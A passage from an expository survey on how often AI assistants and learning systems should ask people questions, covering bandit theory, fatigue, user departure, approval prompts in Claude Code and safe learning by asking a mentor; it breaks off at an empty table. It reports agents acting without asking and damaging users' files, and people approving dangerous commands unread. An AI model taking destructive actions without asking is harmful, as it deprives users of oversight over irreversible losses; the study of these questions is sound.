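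In the usual bandit problem, the learner sees only the result of the action it took. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-action questions may hardly help in this setting. If the rewards of different arms can depend on each other, there are problems in which the regret of any algorithm is at least of order $\sqrt{T-k}$. With $k = 1{,}000$ questions in $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, $\sqrt{T-k}$ is about 95, compared with 100 when the learner never asks.

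A simplified version of their argument uses two restaurants, each slightly better than the other on half of all days. One loses by a slightly larger margin on its bad days, so the other is the better choice on average. Asking which is better today gains little because the difference is small, and the answers never show which is better on average.

If all rewards are independent of each other, the regret is at most of order $\min\{nT/k,\ \sqrt{n(T-k)}\}$, which for two arms and the same numbers is 20 instead of 134. The algorithm uses all its questions in the first $k$ rounds and learns nothing from the answers. It then starts a UCB method that accounts for each arm's variability. The questions help when rewards vary a lot, because the best arm in a round is then often not the one that is usually best. The UCB method learns quickly without help if rewards vary little.

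In this case the timing of the questions does not affect the expected reward, because every round has the same stakes. An assistant could spread the questions out and ask at convenient moments. If the trips differed in value, it would also have to consider which decisions to ask about.

### Asking only while several actions could be best

An algorithm can also decide for itself how many questions it needs. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, propose AURORA, which never sees rewards but can ask an expert to compare two actions. In each round, it works as follows:

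1. It keeps every set of preferences that fits the answers so far reasonably well.
2. For the current situation, it lists the actions that would be best under at least one of those sets.
3. If only one action is left, it takes that action without asking. Otherwise, it chooses two actions from the list and asks which is better.

At first the algorithm chooses at random from the list. Once its estimated regret reaches a limit of order $\sqrt{T}$, it favours the actions that look best.

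Let $\Delta$ be the smallest lead that the best action has over any other action in any situation, and let $d$ measure how complicated the possible preferences are. Ignoring logarithms and the number of actions, the regret and the number of questions are at most of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{T},\ \frac{d}{\Delta}\right\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min\left\{T,\ \frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}\right\}$$

If $d$ is 5 and $\Delta$ is 0.1, the second formula gives 2,500 questions. The full bound multiplies this by the cube of the number of actions. With four actions, the bound is 160,000 questions, which is more than the number of rounds if there are 10,000, so it guarantees only that AURORA won't ask more than once per round. The algorithm may ask far fewer questions in practice.

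Sekhari and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that guarantees regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ must, on some problems, ask a number of questions proportional to $T$. A designer who wants to ask few questions therefore has to accept a weaker guarantee on regret.

The best action is hardest to identify when the top actions are nearly tied, which is also when the choice matters least to the person. Suppose two trains differ in value by 0.01. Telling which is better takes on the order of 10,000 noisy comparisons. Taking the worse train on 10,000 trips would lose only 100 in total, so the comparisons wouldn't be worthwhile even if the burden of each were only 0.1. AURORA would keep asking because its rule depends on whether an action could be best, but not on how much better it could be.

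*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) extends the problem to comparisons between whole sequences of actions. Its algorithm collects many pairs of sequences before asking about any of them. Once the pairs contain enough new information, it chooses which ones to ask about using *D-optimal design*, a statistical method for finding the set of observations that together narrow down the unknown preferences as much as possible. It can stop asking early if a few comparisons provide as much information as asking about every pair once.

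The regret still grows like $\sqrt{T}$, and the number of batches grows only like $d \log T$. With five unknown preferences, 10,000 rounds and the other constants close to 1, the bound gives about 55 batches of roughly 180 pairs each. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that annotators can answer a batch in parallel. A single person can't do this, but might still prefer 55 long sessions to thousands of interruptions.

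Batching doesn't guarantee fewer questions, because the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues still applies. But in a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the version with D-optimal design performed best and needed significantly fewer comparisons than the versions without it. The answers came from the task's reward function, not from people.

Other recent work reduces regret without limiting the number of questions. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, prove that learning from comparisons can be as statistically efficient as learning from rewards, but their algorithm asks for a comparison in every round. They also point out a constant that can make bounds in this field very weak. It arises because answers in the Bradley–Terry model hardly change once one option is far better than another, and it exceeds 22,000 if values range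 from −5 to 5. The regret bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues grows with the square root of a constant of this kind, so a constant this large would multiply the bound by about 150.

### Counting the labels needed

A company that trains a language model on human preferences often has a fixed collection of answer pairs and wants to know which answer people prefer in each. The *label complexity* of a method is the number of human judgements it needs to get every pair right with high probability. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) reduces this number by ignoring pairs whose winner is already clear.

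Suppose the estimated difference in value is 3 for one pair, with a margin of error of 2. The true difference is probably between 1 and 5, so the first answer wins. For another pair the estimate is 0.2 with a margin of 0.5, so either answer could win. A method that tries to reduce the largest margin asks about the first pair, although the result is no longer in doubt. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the largest value of

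$$\text{margin of error} - |\text{estimated difference}|$$

This is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

To show how many labels this can save, they analyse $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small difference of $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a difference of 1. The number of labels needed falls from order $d/\varepsilon^2$ to order $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 20 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is a drop from 2,000 to 120, ignoring constants and logarithms.

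However, about 100 of the 120 labels go to the pair that people barely distinguish. Zhao and Jun argue that a model of human preferences should capture such fine differences, and a company may want such a model. An assistant that serves one person would do better to leave the pair undecided, because both answers would be almost equally good.

Their other algorithm has a guarantee for each problem, but it has to ask about all its selected pairs again at the end, because the proof requires answers that didn't influence which pairs the algorithm chose. This might be acceptable when a company can send the pairs to new annotators, but a single person would notice the repetition.

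### Learning which questions to drop

A service with many users can learn from some of them which questions it doesn't need to ask the others. *Survey Bandits with Regret Guarantees* (Krishnamurthy and Athey, 2020) studies a system that asks each new user some questions from a survey, chooses an action and measures the reward. Its example is a website that recommends charities and might use the amount donated as the reward.

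The system predicts the reward of each action from a weighted sum of the user's answers. It starts with the full survey and, for each action, keeps a range of plausible weights for each question. A designer supplies a threshold, assuming that every nonzero weight exceeds it. When the whole range for a question falls below the threshold, the system treats its weight as zero. It stops asking the question once it treats the weight as zero for every action.

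The regret of the main version grows like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the threshold is too high, this version may drop a useful question and perform badly. A more cautious version drops a question only if the best estimate of its weight is also exactly zero. This version can tolerate a badly chosen threshold, but its regret bound grows like $T^{3/4}$.

Krishnamurthy and Athey simulated 100,000 users and a survey of 50 questions, only two of which affected the rewards. Asking every user the full survey would take 5 million questions, while asking only the two useful ones would take 200,000. When every action was best for some users, both versions of their algorithm eventually dropped all 48 useless questions.

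Adding two actions that were never best made the surveys longer. The system rarely took those actions, so it was slow to learn that the questions about them didn't matter. Krishnamurthy and Athey's solution is to ask first about the actions the system takes most often, and stop when no answer to the remaining questions could change its choice. This shortens the survey without changing the regret.

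Early users answer long surveys so that later users don't have to. That may be reasonable for a charity website, where nobody answers more than one survey. A personal assistant that started from scratch with each user would give every user a long survey.

### From many annotators to one person

Sekhari and colleagues treat the roughly 30,000 pieces of human feedback used to train InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, as a small number. A person answering ten questions a day would take more than eight years to provide that many.

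A single person's answers may also contain less information than the bounds assume. The $1/\Delta^2$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$ terms come from averaging out independent mistakes, which doesn't work if one traveller keeps repeating the same answer about two hotels. An assistant can ask about different hotels instead, if it knows how their features relate to each other.

The bounds for best-action questions look more practical until one considers what each answer contains. An assistant that makes three decisions a day makes about 1,000 in a year. If it has ten options each time and learns about losses only by asking, the guarantee of Russo and colleagues, with its constants restored, is

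$$2\min\left\{T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{k}},\ \frac{T^2 \ln n}{k^2}\right\}$$

With 100 questions, or about two a week, this comes to about 0.43 per decision, where the largest possible loss is 1. With 215 questions, or about four a week, it falls to 0.1. But the traveller would have to rate all ten options without error for each question, a total of 2,150 ratings.

These results also count every question equally, although rating ten itineraries takes much longer than choosing between two. Bandits with knapsacks can account for this because each action can use a different amount of the budget. For example, a designer could allow ten minutes of questions a week and deduct more time per question when the person is busy. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* studies a version in which the amount depends on the action and the round, but not on how many questions the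 person has just answered.

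## People who learn, tire or leave while being asked

The bandit algorithms in the previous sections assume that trying an arm gives the system information about the arm without changing it. But a person who has answered a hundred questions may be more tired, may have worked out what they want, or may have left.

Suppose a reminder is worth 1 to someone who had none the day before and 0.2 to someone who had one. Sending it every day earns 0.2 a day, and never sending it earns 0. A standard bandit algorithm compares these averages and chooses to send it every day. Sending it every second day would earn 0.5 a day, but the algorithm doesn't consider that schedule because its only arms are sending and not sending. *Rested* bandit models cover this kind of decline, which is caused by the system's own actions. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2020) gives the example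 of a listener who gets bored with one genre of songs, and contrasts it with content that goes out of date whatever the system does.

To handle such effects, a system has to keep track of the person's condition as well as its belief about their preferences. If $b$ is the belief and $s$ is the person's condition, the value of an action $a$ is

$$Q(b, s, a) = r(b, s, a) + \gamma\,E[V(b', s')]$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $V$ is the most the system can expect afterwards and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. In an ordinary bandit problem, $s$ never changes. Here a question changes both $b$ and $s$, so a question that looks worthwhile today may be a mistake because of the condition in which it leaves the person. Planning over every combination of beliefs and conditions quickly becomes too slow, so most methods track only one kind of change.

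### People who are still finding out what they like

A traveller whose tastes stay the same may still change their answer about night trains after taking two of them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies how to help someone in this position. In each round, the person suggests one of several options, called arms, and a robot either takes that arm or chooses another. The person sees the reward, but the robot sees only the suggestions.

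If the person already knows what they like and makes occasional mistakes, the robot can simply take the arm they have suggested most often. Let $f^*$ be the share of suggestions that go to the best arm, $f_i$ the share that go to arm $i$, and $\Delta_i$ how much worse arm $i$ is. However long the robot runs, its expected regret is at most

$$\sum_i \frac{\Delta_i}{(\sqrt{f^*} - \sqrt{f_i})^2}$$

If two arms differ by 0.1, this limit is 0.25 when the person suggests the better arm 90% of the time and about 5 when they suggest it 60% of the time.

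The same rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning. Suppose the traveller always suggests whichever kind of train has been better so far. Their first night train is noisy, so they suggest day trains from then on, and the robot never books another night train, even if most are quiet. The robot treats every repeated suggestion as further evidence, as the game managers did with players surrounded by monsters.

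To avoid this, the robot can occasionally choose each arm without the person's suggestion, doing so less often as time goes on. Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret per round then shrinks to zero, provided the person suggests the arm with the best record so far more often than any other arm.

People who choose badly on their own can be easy for a robot to help. Under a rule called *win-stay, lose-shift*, someone repeats their last choice if it succeeded and otherwise switches at random. They never settle on the best arm, but each suggestion reveals whether the last arm succeeded, so the robot can work out every reward and run the best bandit algorithm itself. In general, if the robot is to choose wrongly among $N$ arms with probability at most $f$, the suggestions must carry at least $(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$ bits of information about which arm is best. With four arms and a 10% error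 rate, the minimum is 0.8 bits.

Chan and colleagues simulated five kinds of learner on a bandit problem with four arms and 50 rounds, and trained a neural network to assist each one. The table shows how much the assistance changed the total reward.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
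| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Noisy upper confidence rule | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The Gittins index is close to the best way to play this game alone, so the robot could barely improve on it. When the robot assumed that people already knew their preferences, it made four of the five learners worse off. A wrong model of how people learn can also do harm. A robot trained to help Gittins-index players did worse with three of the other four learners than a robot that ignored learning. The learners were all simulated, so the experiment doesn't show which model an assistant should use.

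In another version, the robot chose whether to act or let the person act. It learned to try the arms first so the person could see the results, then to watch what they chose, and then to take over. For the travel assistant, this suggests booking one short trip by night train before asking whether the traveller likes night trains. But the trip is itself an intrusive probe, because a bad night's sleep bothers people more than most questions do.

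A recommender system has a similar difficulty, because it records whether someone accepts a suggestion but not how much they enjoyed it. Yao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, model a user who keeps a range of plausible values for each option. The user rejects a recommendation only if some other option's whole range lies above the recommended option's range. A rejection is therefore more informative than an acceptance, but an early rejection may reflect one unlucky experience.

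Their algorithm first collects acceptances without drawing conclusions from the rejections. Once it has enough, it recommends the option with the fewest acceptances each time and drops any option the user rejects, until one is left. In the simplest case, the chance of ending with the wrong option is at most $\delta$ if the first stage collects

$$\left(\frac{2K}{\delta}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

acceptances, where $K$ is the number of options and $\alpha$ measures how willing the user is to explore. With five options and $\alpha = 1$, an error rate of 5% requires 200 acceptances and an error rate of 1% requires 1,000. If the system could see how good each experience was, the number of trials would grow only like $\log(1/\delta)$, which is an increase of about half. A more adventurous user, with $\alpha = 2$, shortens the first stage from 200 acceptances to about 14 but lengthens the second.

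This gap is a reason to ask direct questions occasionally. A system that only observes what someone accepts may need hundreds of recommendations to learn what it could have learned from a few ratings.

Watching people also becomes less useful once they trust the system. In the model of *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021), users follow a moderately good recommender blindly, so it can't learn from departures from its advice. The number of users it needs for the next improvement grows exponentially with the quality of its current knowledge. Adding a third message that signals low confidence keeps the total loss below a constant. An assistant that relies on corrections might have a similar problem, since participants in Zheng and colleagues' study checked recommendations less carefully after answering questions.

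### Fatigue and recovery

When someone ignores a question they would have answered a week earlier, a system that doesn't track fatigue may treat this as a lack of interest in the subject. HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk more, accounts for such fatigue. Its suggestions interrupt people much as questions do. In the first trial, 37 adults used the app for 42 days, and at each of five times a day it sent a suggestion with probability 0.3. The suggestions had less effect on activity the longer people had been in the study.

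For the second trial, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, added a running measure of burden:

$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the app has sent a suggestion since time } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With five decisions a day, the burden of a suggestion halves in just under three days. If the app sent a suggestion at every decision, $X$ would approach 20.

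The algorithm then estimates how much another suggestion would reduce future activity by adding to this burden. If $H(X,1)$ is the expected total of later rewards after sending a suggestion and $H(X,0)$ is the total after not sending one, the estimated harm is

$$\eta(X) = \gamma\,[H(X,0) - H(X,1)]$$

The app sends a suggestion with a probability equal to its confidence that the immediate benefit exceeds $\eta(X)$, kept between 10% and 80%. So $\eta$ works like a question penalty, but the algorithm estimates it from people's behaviour and the designer doesn't set it. Because $\eta$ counts only the burden that leads people to walk less, it leaves out irritation that doesn't change how much they walk.

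In simulations based on the first trial, the algorithm earned more reward than Thompson sampling for 29 of the 37 people. The average gain was about 30 over 450 decisions, with rewards measured as the logarithm of steps. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the burden term, because the new algorithm also corrected for errors in its model of people's usual activity.

Early results from the second trial showed that the burden term reacted too slowly. One person who was receiving many suggestions began to respond less around 10 July, but the algorithm didn't send fewer until 16 July. Seven of the first eight participants walked more than in the week before they got the app, and the average increase across all eight was 125 steps in the half hour after each decision time. There was no comparison group, so some of that increase may have come from the novelty of being in a study.

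Learners on the language app Duolingo show a narrower kind of fatigue, in that they tire of individual messages. The app reminds them to practise with messages chosen from a prewritten set. According to Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo*, an analysis of about 200 million reminders confirmed that learners respond best to ones they haven't seen before, and that this effect wears off. Yancey and Settles (2020), in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, therefore lower the score of any reminder the learner has seen recently and let the score recover over time. An ordinary bandit algorithm would instead find the most effective reminder and send it every day.

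Duolingo bases the recovery on the forgetting curve it uses to predict when people will forget a word. As Duolingo's *How we learn how you learn* explains, that curve depends on the number of days since the last practice and on a half-life. A penalty with this shape can take the form

$$\text{score} = s - p \times 2^{-d/h}$$

where $s$ is the reminder's usual success rate, $p$ is the penalty right after sending it, $d$ is the number of days since then and $h$ is the half-life. Suppose one reminder works 10% of the time, with a penalty of 2 percentage points and a half-life of ten days, and a new one works 9% of the time. The system should then prefer the new one until ten days after it last sent the other.

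In a test with real users, the algorithm raised daily active users by 0.5% and new-user retention by 2%, compared with what Yancey and Settles call a strong baseline. These figures don't measure whether people minded the reminders. The algorithm chose only which reminder to send, so it couldn't decide to send a tired learner none. In *Is now a good time?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) worked on whether to send a notification at Twitter, where too many could lead people to turn them off. They report that using an algorithm to plan when to send notifications improved retention in a live experiment.

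The system could also learn how quickly each kind of message recovers. In *Recovering Bandits* (2019), the reward of each arm is an unknown function of the time since the system last used it. This is more flexible than a fixed half-life, but the system has much more to learn. With five kinds of question and up to 14 days between uses, it might need to estimate 70 numbers for one person, who would have to put up with badly timed questions in the process.

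Rough estimates of fatigue may be good enough. *A Reliability-aware Multi-armed Bandit Approach to Learn and Select Users* (2020) studies electricity customers who agree to use less power on request, and who respond less after several requests in a row. Its model assumes that they recover fully after one day's rest, which the paper suggests may be too optimistic. In simulations, the algorithm still came within 5% of the target after a few days, even when its estimates of fatigue were wrong. But the simulated customers did recover in a day, so the simulations didn't test how well the algorithm works when that assumption is false.

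### Tired answers and changed preferences

HeartSteps and Duolingo show that people act on messages less often with repeated contact, but neither measured whether people's answers also become less accurate. Someone who responds less often might still answer carefully when they do respond.

If the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 70%, the value of the travel assistant's booking question falls from 2 to 1. At 60%, the question is worth nothing, because the assistant can do equally well by booking the fast journey without asking. If accuracy fell to 55% and the assistant still assumed 80%, it would earn 5.5 on average by following the answers, less than the 6 it would earn by never asking.

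Answers can also improve with repetition. Chan and colleagues' simulated learners know more about each option after trying it, and people who used the toolbars in Hui and Boutilier's study tended to value them more highly than those who only read descriptions. So if the traveller says "time" in March and "money" in May, they may have been tired in May, or may have found out in April that fast trains aren't worth the price. The assistant should ignore the May answer if the traveller was tired, but act on it if they had learned something. To tell fatigue from learning, a designer could randomly vary how many questions come before a given one and compare the answers with what people later choose.

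Asking could even change the preference itself. Someone who had never thought about seats might start to care after an assistant asks about them several times. The evidence here is indirect. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study accepted more recommendations, but that may be because they checked them less, not because they wanted something new. HeartSteps can't settle the question either, because its suggestions are meant to change what people do. Most of the models treat preferences as fixed. In the assistive bandit, for example, the true value of each arm stays the same, and only the person's knowledge of it changes.

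### Users who leave

Leaving ends both the benefit to the user and the system's chance to learn. Suppose a relationship with an assistant is worth 60 if it never asks anything, and each question closes half of the remaining gap to 100. Each question also carries a 5% chance that the user leaves, after which the relationship is worth nothing. The expected value after $n$ questions is

$$0.95^n\,\big[60 + 40(1 - 0.5^n)\big]$$

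| Questions | Value if the user stays | Chance that the user stays | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| 1 | 80 | 95% | 76 |
| 2 | 90 | 90.3% | 81.2 |
| 3 | 95 | 85.7% | 81.5 |
| 4 | 97.5 | 81.5% | 79.4 |

Three questions are best. A fourth would add 2.5 to the value of the relationship but create a 5% risk of losing 97.5, an expected loss of about 4.9. The expected loss for the first question is only 4. The expected loss from asking grows as the assistant becomes more useful, because the user and the assistant have more to lose.

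The risk may also grow with each question. If it is 5% for the first question, 6% for the second and 7% for the third, then two questions have an expected value of 80.4 and three have 78.9, so the assistant should stop after two.

*Dynamic Learning of Sequential Choice Bandit Problem under Marketing Fatigue* (2019) counts the loss of a user as a separate penalty. A company sends a sequence of messages and tries to maximise

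$$\text{expected revenue} - c \times P(\text{user leaves})$$

where $c$ is what it loses when someone unsubscribes or deletes the app. Departures also cut off information. If 20% of users leave after each message, 1,000 users provide 1,000 reactions to the first message but only 640 to the third. Those 640 are probably more patient than average, so the third message may look better than it is.

The chance of leaving often depends on a limit that the system can't see. Johari and Schmit (2018), in *Learning with Abandonment*, consider a user who tolerates anything up to a fixed threshold and leaves for good once the system exceeds it. It seems natural to start gently and increase the pressure for as long as the user stays. They prove that this doesn't help. The best policy is to choose the same level $x$ every time, the one that maximises

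$$r(x)\,(1 - F(x))$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward and $F(x)$ is the share of users whose threshold is below $x$.

For example, suppose people's limits are spread evenly between zero and ten questions a week, and each question is worth 1. Asking five questions a week drives away half of the users and yields 2.5 per original user each week. Asking three in the first week and five after that yields 2.1 in the first week and 2.5 in each later one. The first week shows that the remaining users tolerate at least three questions, but this doesn't change the plan to ask them five.

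If a person's limit instead changes independently every week, each week brings a new risk of losing them, so the best number is lower. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, it falls from 5 to about 2.4.

Gradual learning becomes useful when people show annoyance before they leave. *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience* (2021) lists signs of annoyance such as closing an advertisement, disliking a recommended item or ignoring an email. In Johari and Schmit's version with such warnings, the best policy raises and lowers the pressure to search for the user's limit, but stops before finding it exactly. At some point a better estimate isn't worth another annoyed reaction, even if the user would never leave. The policy starts above the level that would be best without warnings when people rarely leave, and below it when they leave easily and long-term results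 matter.

Users also differ in what keeps them interested. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies a site that recommends one of two categories of article to each visitor until the visitor leaves. In the paper's example, a visitor who doesn't click leaves at once. Type X visitors, who make up 40% of the total, click on the first category 50% of the time and the second 40% of the time. The rest are type Y and click 28% and 39% of the time, respectively.

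The best policy starts with the second category and switches to the first at about the seventh recommendation. By then, visitors who are still clicking have a 44% chance of being type X. The first category is still slightly less likely to get the next click (37.6% compared with 39.4%), but type X visitors stay much longer when they see it, so it gets more clicks in total. A rule that maximizes only the chance of the next click would not switch until a visitor had clicked 20 times.

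Because the best policy isn't a fixed arm, an algorithm that compares only fixed arms has regret proportional to the number of visitors. But in this example, switching gains only about 17 clicks per million visitors over always recommending the second category. Ben-Porat and colleagues also give an algorithm for two types and two categories that learns which policy to use. Its regret grows as the square root of the number of visitors, up to logarithmic factors.

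These models reward a system for keeping people, whether or not staying is good for them. They count it as a loss if a traveller switches to a better assistant, and as a success if the traveller answers every question with growing irritation because all their bookings are in the app. Departures are therefore evidence only of irritation bad enough to make someone leave, and only among people who could easily do so.

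## When the price of asking is set wrongly

An assistant that asks only when a question is worth more than its price needs the right price. The travel assistant's booking question is worth 2, and its true price to the traveller at a quiet moment is 0.84, so asking gains 1.16. If someone sets the price to 3 by mistake, the assistant never asks and the traveller misses that gain on every trip. If the price is set to 0, the assistant also asks about the seat, which is worth only 0.1, so each seat question does 0.74 of net harm. The losses are similar in size, but the traveller is more likely to notice an extra question than a missing one.

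### Who sets the price

The traveller bears the burden of each question, but other people usually decide most of how much weight the assistant gives that burden. Developers influence the weight in training, because a model that earns less reward for long conversations learns to ask less. The company that deploys the assistant chooses the default settings. The system can also estimate the weight from the user's behaviour, as HeartSteps did for its suggestions.

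A company's interests can lead it to set the price of asking too high or too low. If it charges for usage, it may earn more from an agent that works for hours than from one that waits for answers. If it worries about liability, it may prefer an agent that asks about everything, because a user who approved an action shares the blame for it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that an automated check would take over most of these decisions on several plans. The company argued that this was safer and reported that business customers who adopted auto mode proposed about 25% more code changes, though those customers may have been more productive anyway. Users can also gain from fewer interruptions, but Anthropic benefits from the new default and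 ran or commissioned the tests that support it.

A system's own estimates can fail as well. *iPrefBench* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone for someone. With more of the user's history, the agents asked fewer questions, and a larger share of those questions were necessary. But one model, Qwen3.8-27B, asked about only 21.2% of the things it could learn no other way, down from 33.6% with less history. When agents looked for ambiguities before starting, they asked more necessary questions but also more unnecessary ones. Changing the price of asking would probably involve a similar trade-off, since it changes how readily a system asks but not how well it recognises what it doesn't know.

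### Complaints, silence and corrections

If the price of asking is too low, the system asks pointless questions and users can complain. If it is too high, the system doesn't ask, so it gets no answers that could show its guesses were wrong. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a similar formal problem. A learner predicts 1 or 0 for each item and finds out the truth only if it predicts 1, so a learner that always predicts 0 never sees evidence against its predictions. In the same way, a person finds out whether an apple is good only by biting it.

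People usually correct an assistant without waiting for it to ask. Suppose the travel assistant always books the fast journey, which is wrong 40% of the time, and the traveller complains about half of the wrong bookings. The chance of ten trips without a complaint is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. A price of asking that causes frequent, visible mistakes is therefore unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

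*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected something. The agent might have avoided some of these by asking, so a developer could lower the price of asking for the kinds of task where corrections are common.

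But a correction doesn't show why the system failed to ask. The price of asking may have been too high, or the system may have been too sure of its guess. A lack of corrections is also ambiguous. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered clarifying questions made fewer requests about their preferences afterwards. The questions had probably settled some of those preferences, but these people were also checking the recommendations less.

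The assistant can get better evidence by asking a few questions regardless of the price of asking, like the random test probes in Kapoor and Horvitz's study. If it asks the booking question on one trip in 20, the average burden is about 0.04 per trip, compared with a possible loss of 1.16. Evidence from one traveller would accumulate very slowly, but a company could pool it across many users.

### How people respond to frequent requests

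A price set too low can also go unnoticed, because people may click "approve" on unnecessary questions instead of complaining. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. At these rates, the answer to a permission prompt can carry at most 0.19 bits of information, while the response to a plan can carry up to 0.96. One question about the plan may therefore reveal more about what the user wants than several about individual commands.

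Most of the 97% are probably approvals of safe commands, so the figure doesn't show how carefully people read the prompts. To test that, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people may be more careful with their own files.

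The testers also added little to the automated check. They refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of being faster. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

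An agent that asks too rarely or too unclearly can cause damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't explain what the command would do.

Claude Code also asks questions that aren't permission prompts. When it stopped work by itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

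A system that learns the price of asking from users' approvals and complaints can easily set it wrongly. Someone who approves 50 requests in a row may not mind the actions, or may have stopped reading. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Complaints can mislead too, because people may be objecting to bad questions, not to all questions. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites two studies of search systems in which users were most satisfied after answering a useful question, but rated a search with a poor question below one with none. Raising the price after a complaint about a poor question could remove the useful questions as well.

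### Decisions that can't be undone

A system that estimated everything correctly could use the same price of asking for routine and irreversible decisions. A question about a deletion bothers someone about as much as a question about a seat, and the value of the question would reflect the higher stakes. But that value can depend on a very small probability, which is difficult to estimate.

Suppose an agent is about to delete some old files to save a little space, and the loss is 1,000 if the user still needs them. Asking first would prevent that loss, so the question is worth 1,000 multiplied by the probability that the user needs the files. If the agent estimates that probability at 0.01%, it values the question at 0.1. This is less than the price of asking, 0.84, so it deletes the files without asking. If the true probability is 1%, the question was actually worth 10, so the agent should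 have asked.

The agent can't easily learn from experience which estimate is right. If the true probability of harm were 1% per deletion, it would still have a 37% chance of deleting 100 sets of files without harm. An assistant making routine bookings can learn from a few mistakes to ask more often, but an agent deleting files would learn this only after causing the harm that asking was meant to prevent.

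Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study learning under this condition. In each of $T$ rounds, an agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product

$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \dots \times \mu_T$$

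which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. A good average isn't enough. An agent that is 99.99% safe in each of 10,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of getting through all of them. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's, and the goal is for this total to approach zero as $T$ grows.

The agent never sees the payoffs, so it has to generalise from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, with a loss of safety of at most a constant times the distance between the two. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks.

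That assumption isn't enough by itself. They prove that for any algorithm that asks in a shrinking share of rounds, there are problems in which catastrophe becomes almost certain, even with a perfectly safe mentor. For example, if a line is divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action, an agent that asks about only 1,000 of them has to guess in the rest and is wrong half the time. If each wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million rounds is about 1 in 77,000.

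So they also assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Their algorithm then works as follows:

1. It uses Hedge, the method of weighted options from the work on best-action queries, to choose a policy that proposes an action.
2. With a small probability, it asks the mentor at random and updates the weights.
3. Otherwise, it asks if the mentor has never given that answer in a similar situation.
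4. If the mentor has, it takes the proposed action.

Hedge keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake small. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, then over $T$ rounds regret shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows at most like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, up to logarithms. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives rates of $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ for regret and $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ for questions with a similar algorithm. The table shows these rates for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

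| Numbers describing a situation | Questions (2024) | Regret (2024) | Questions (2025) | Regret (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
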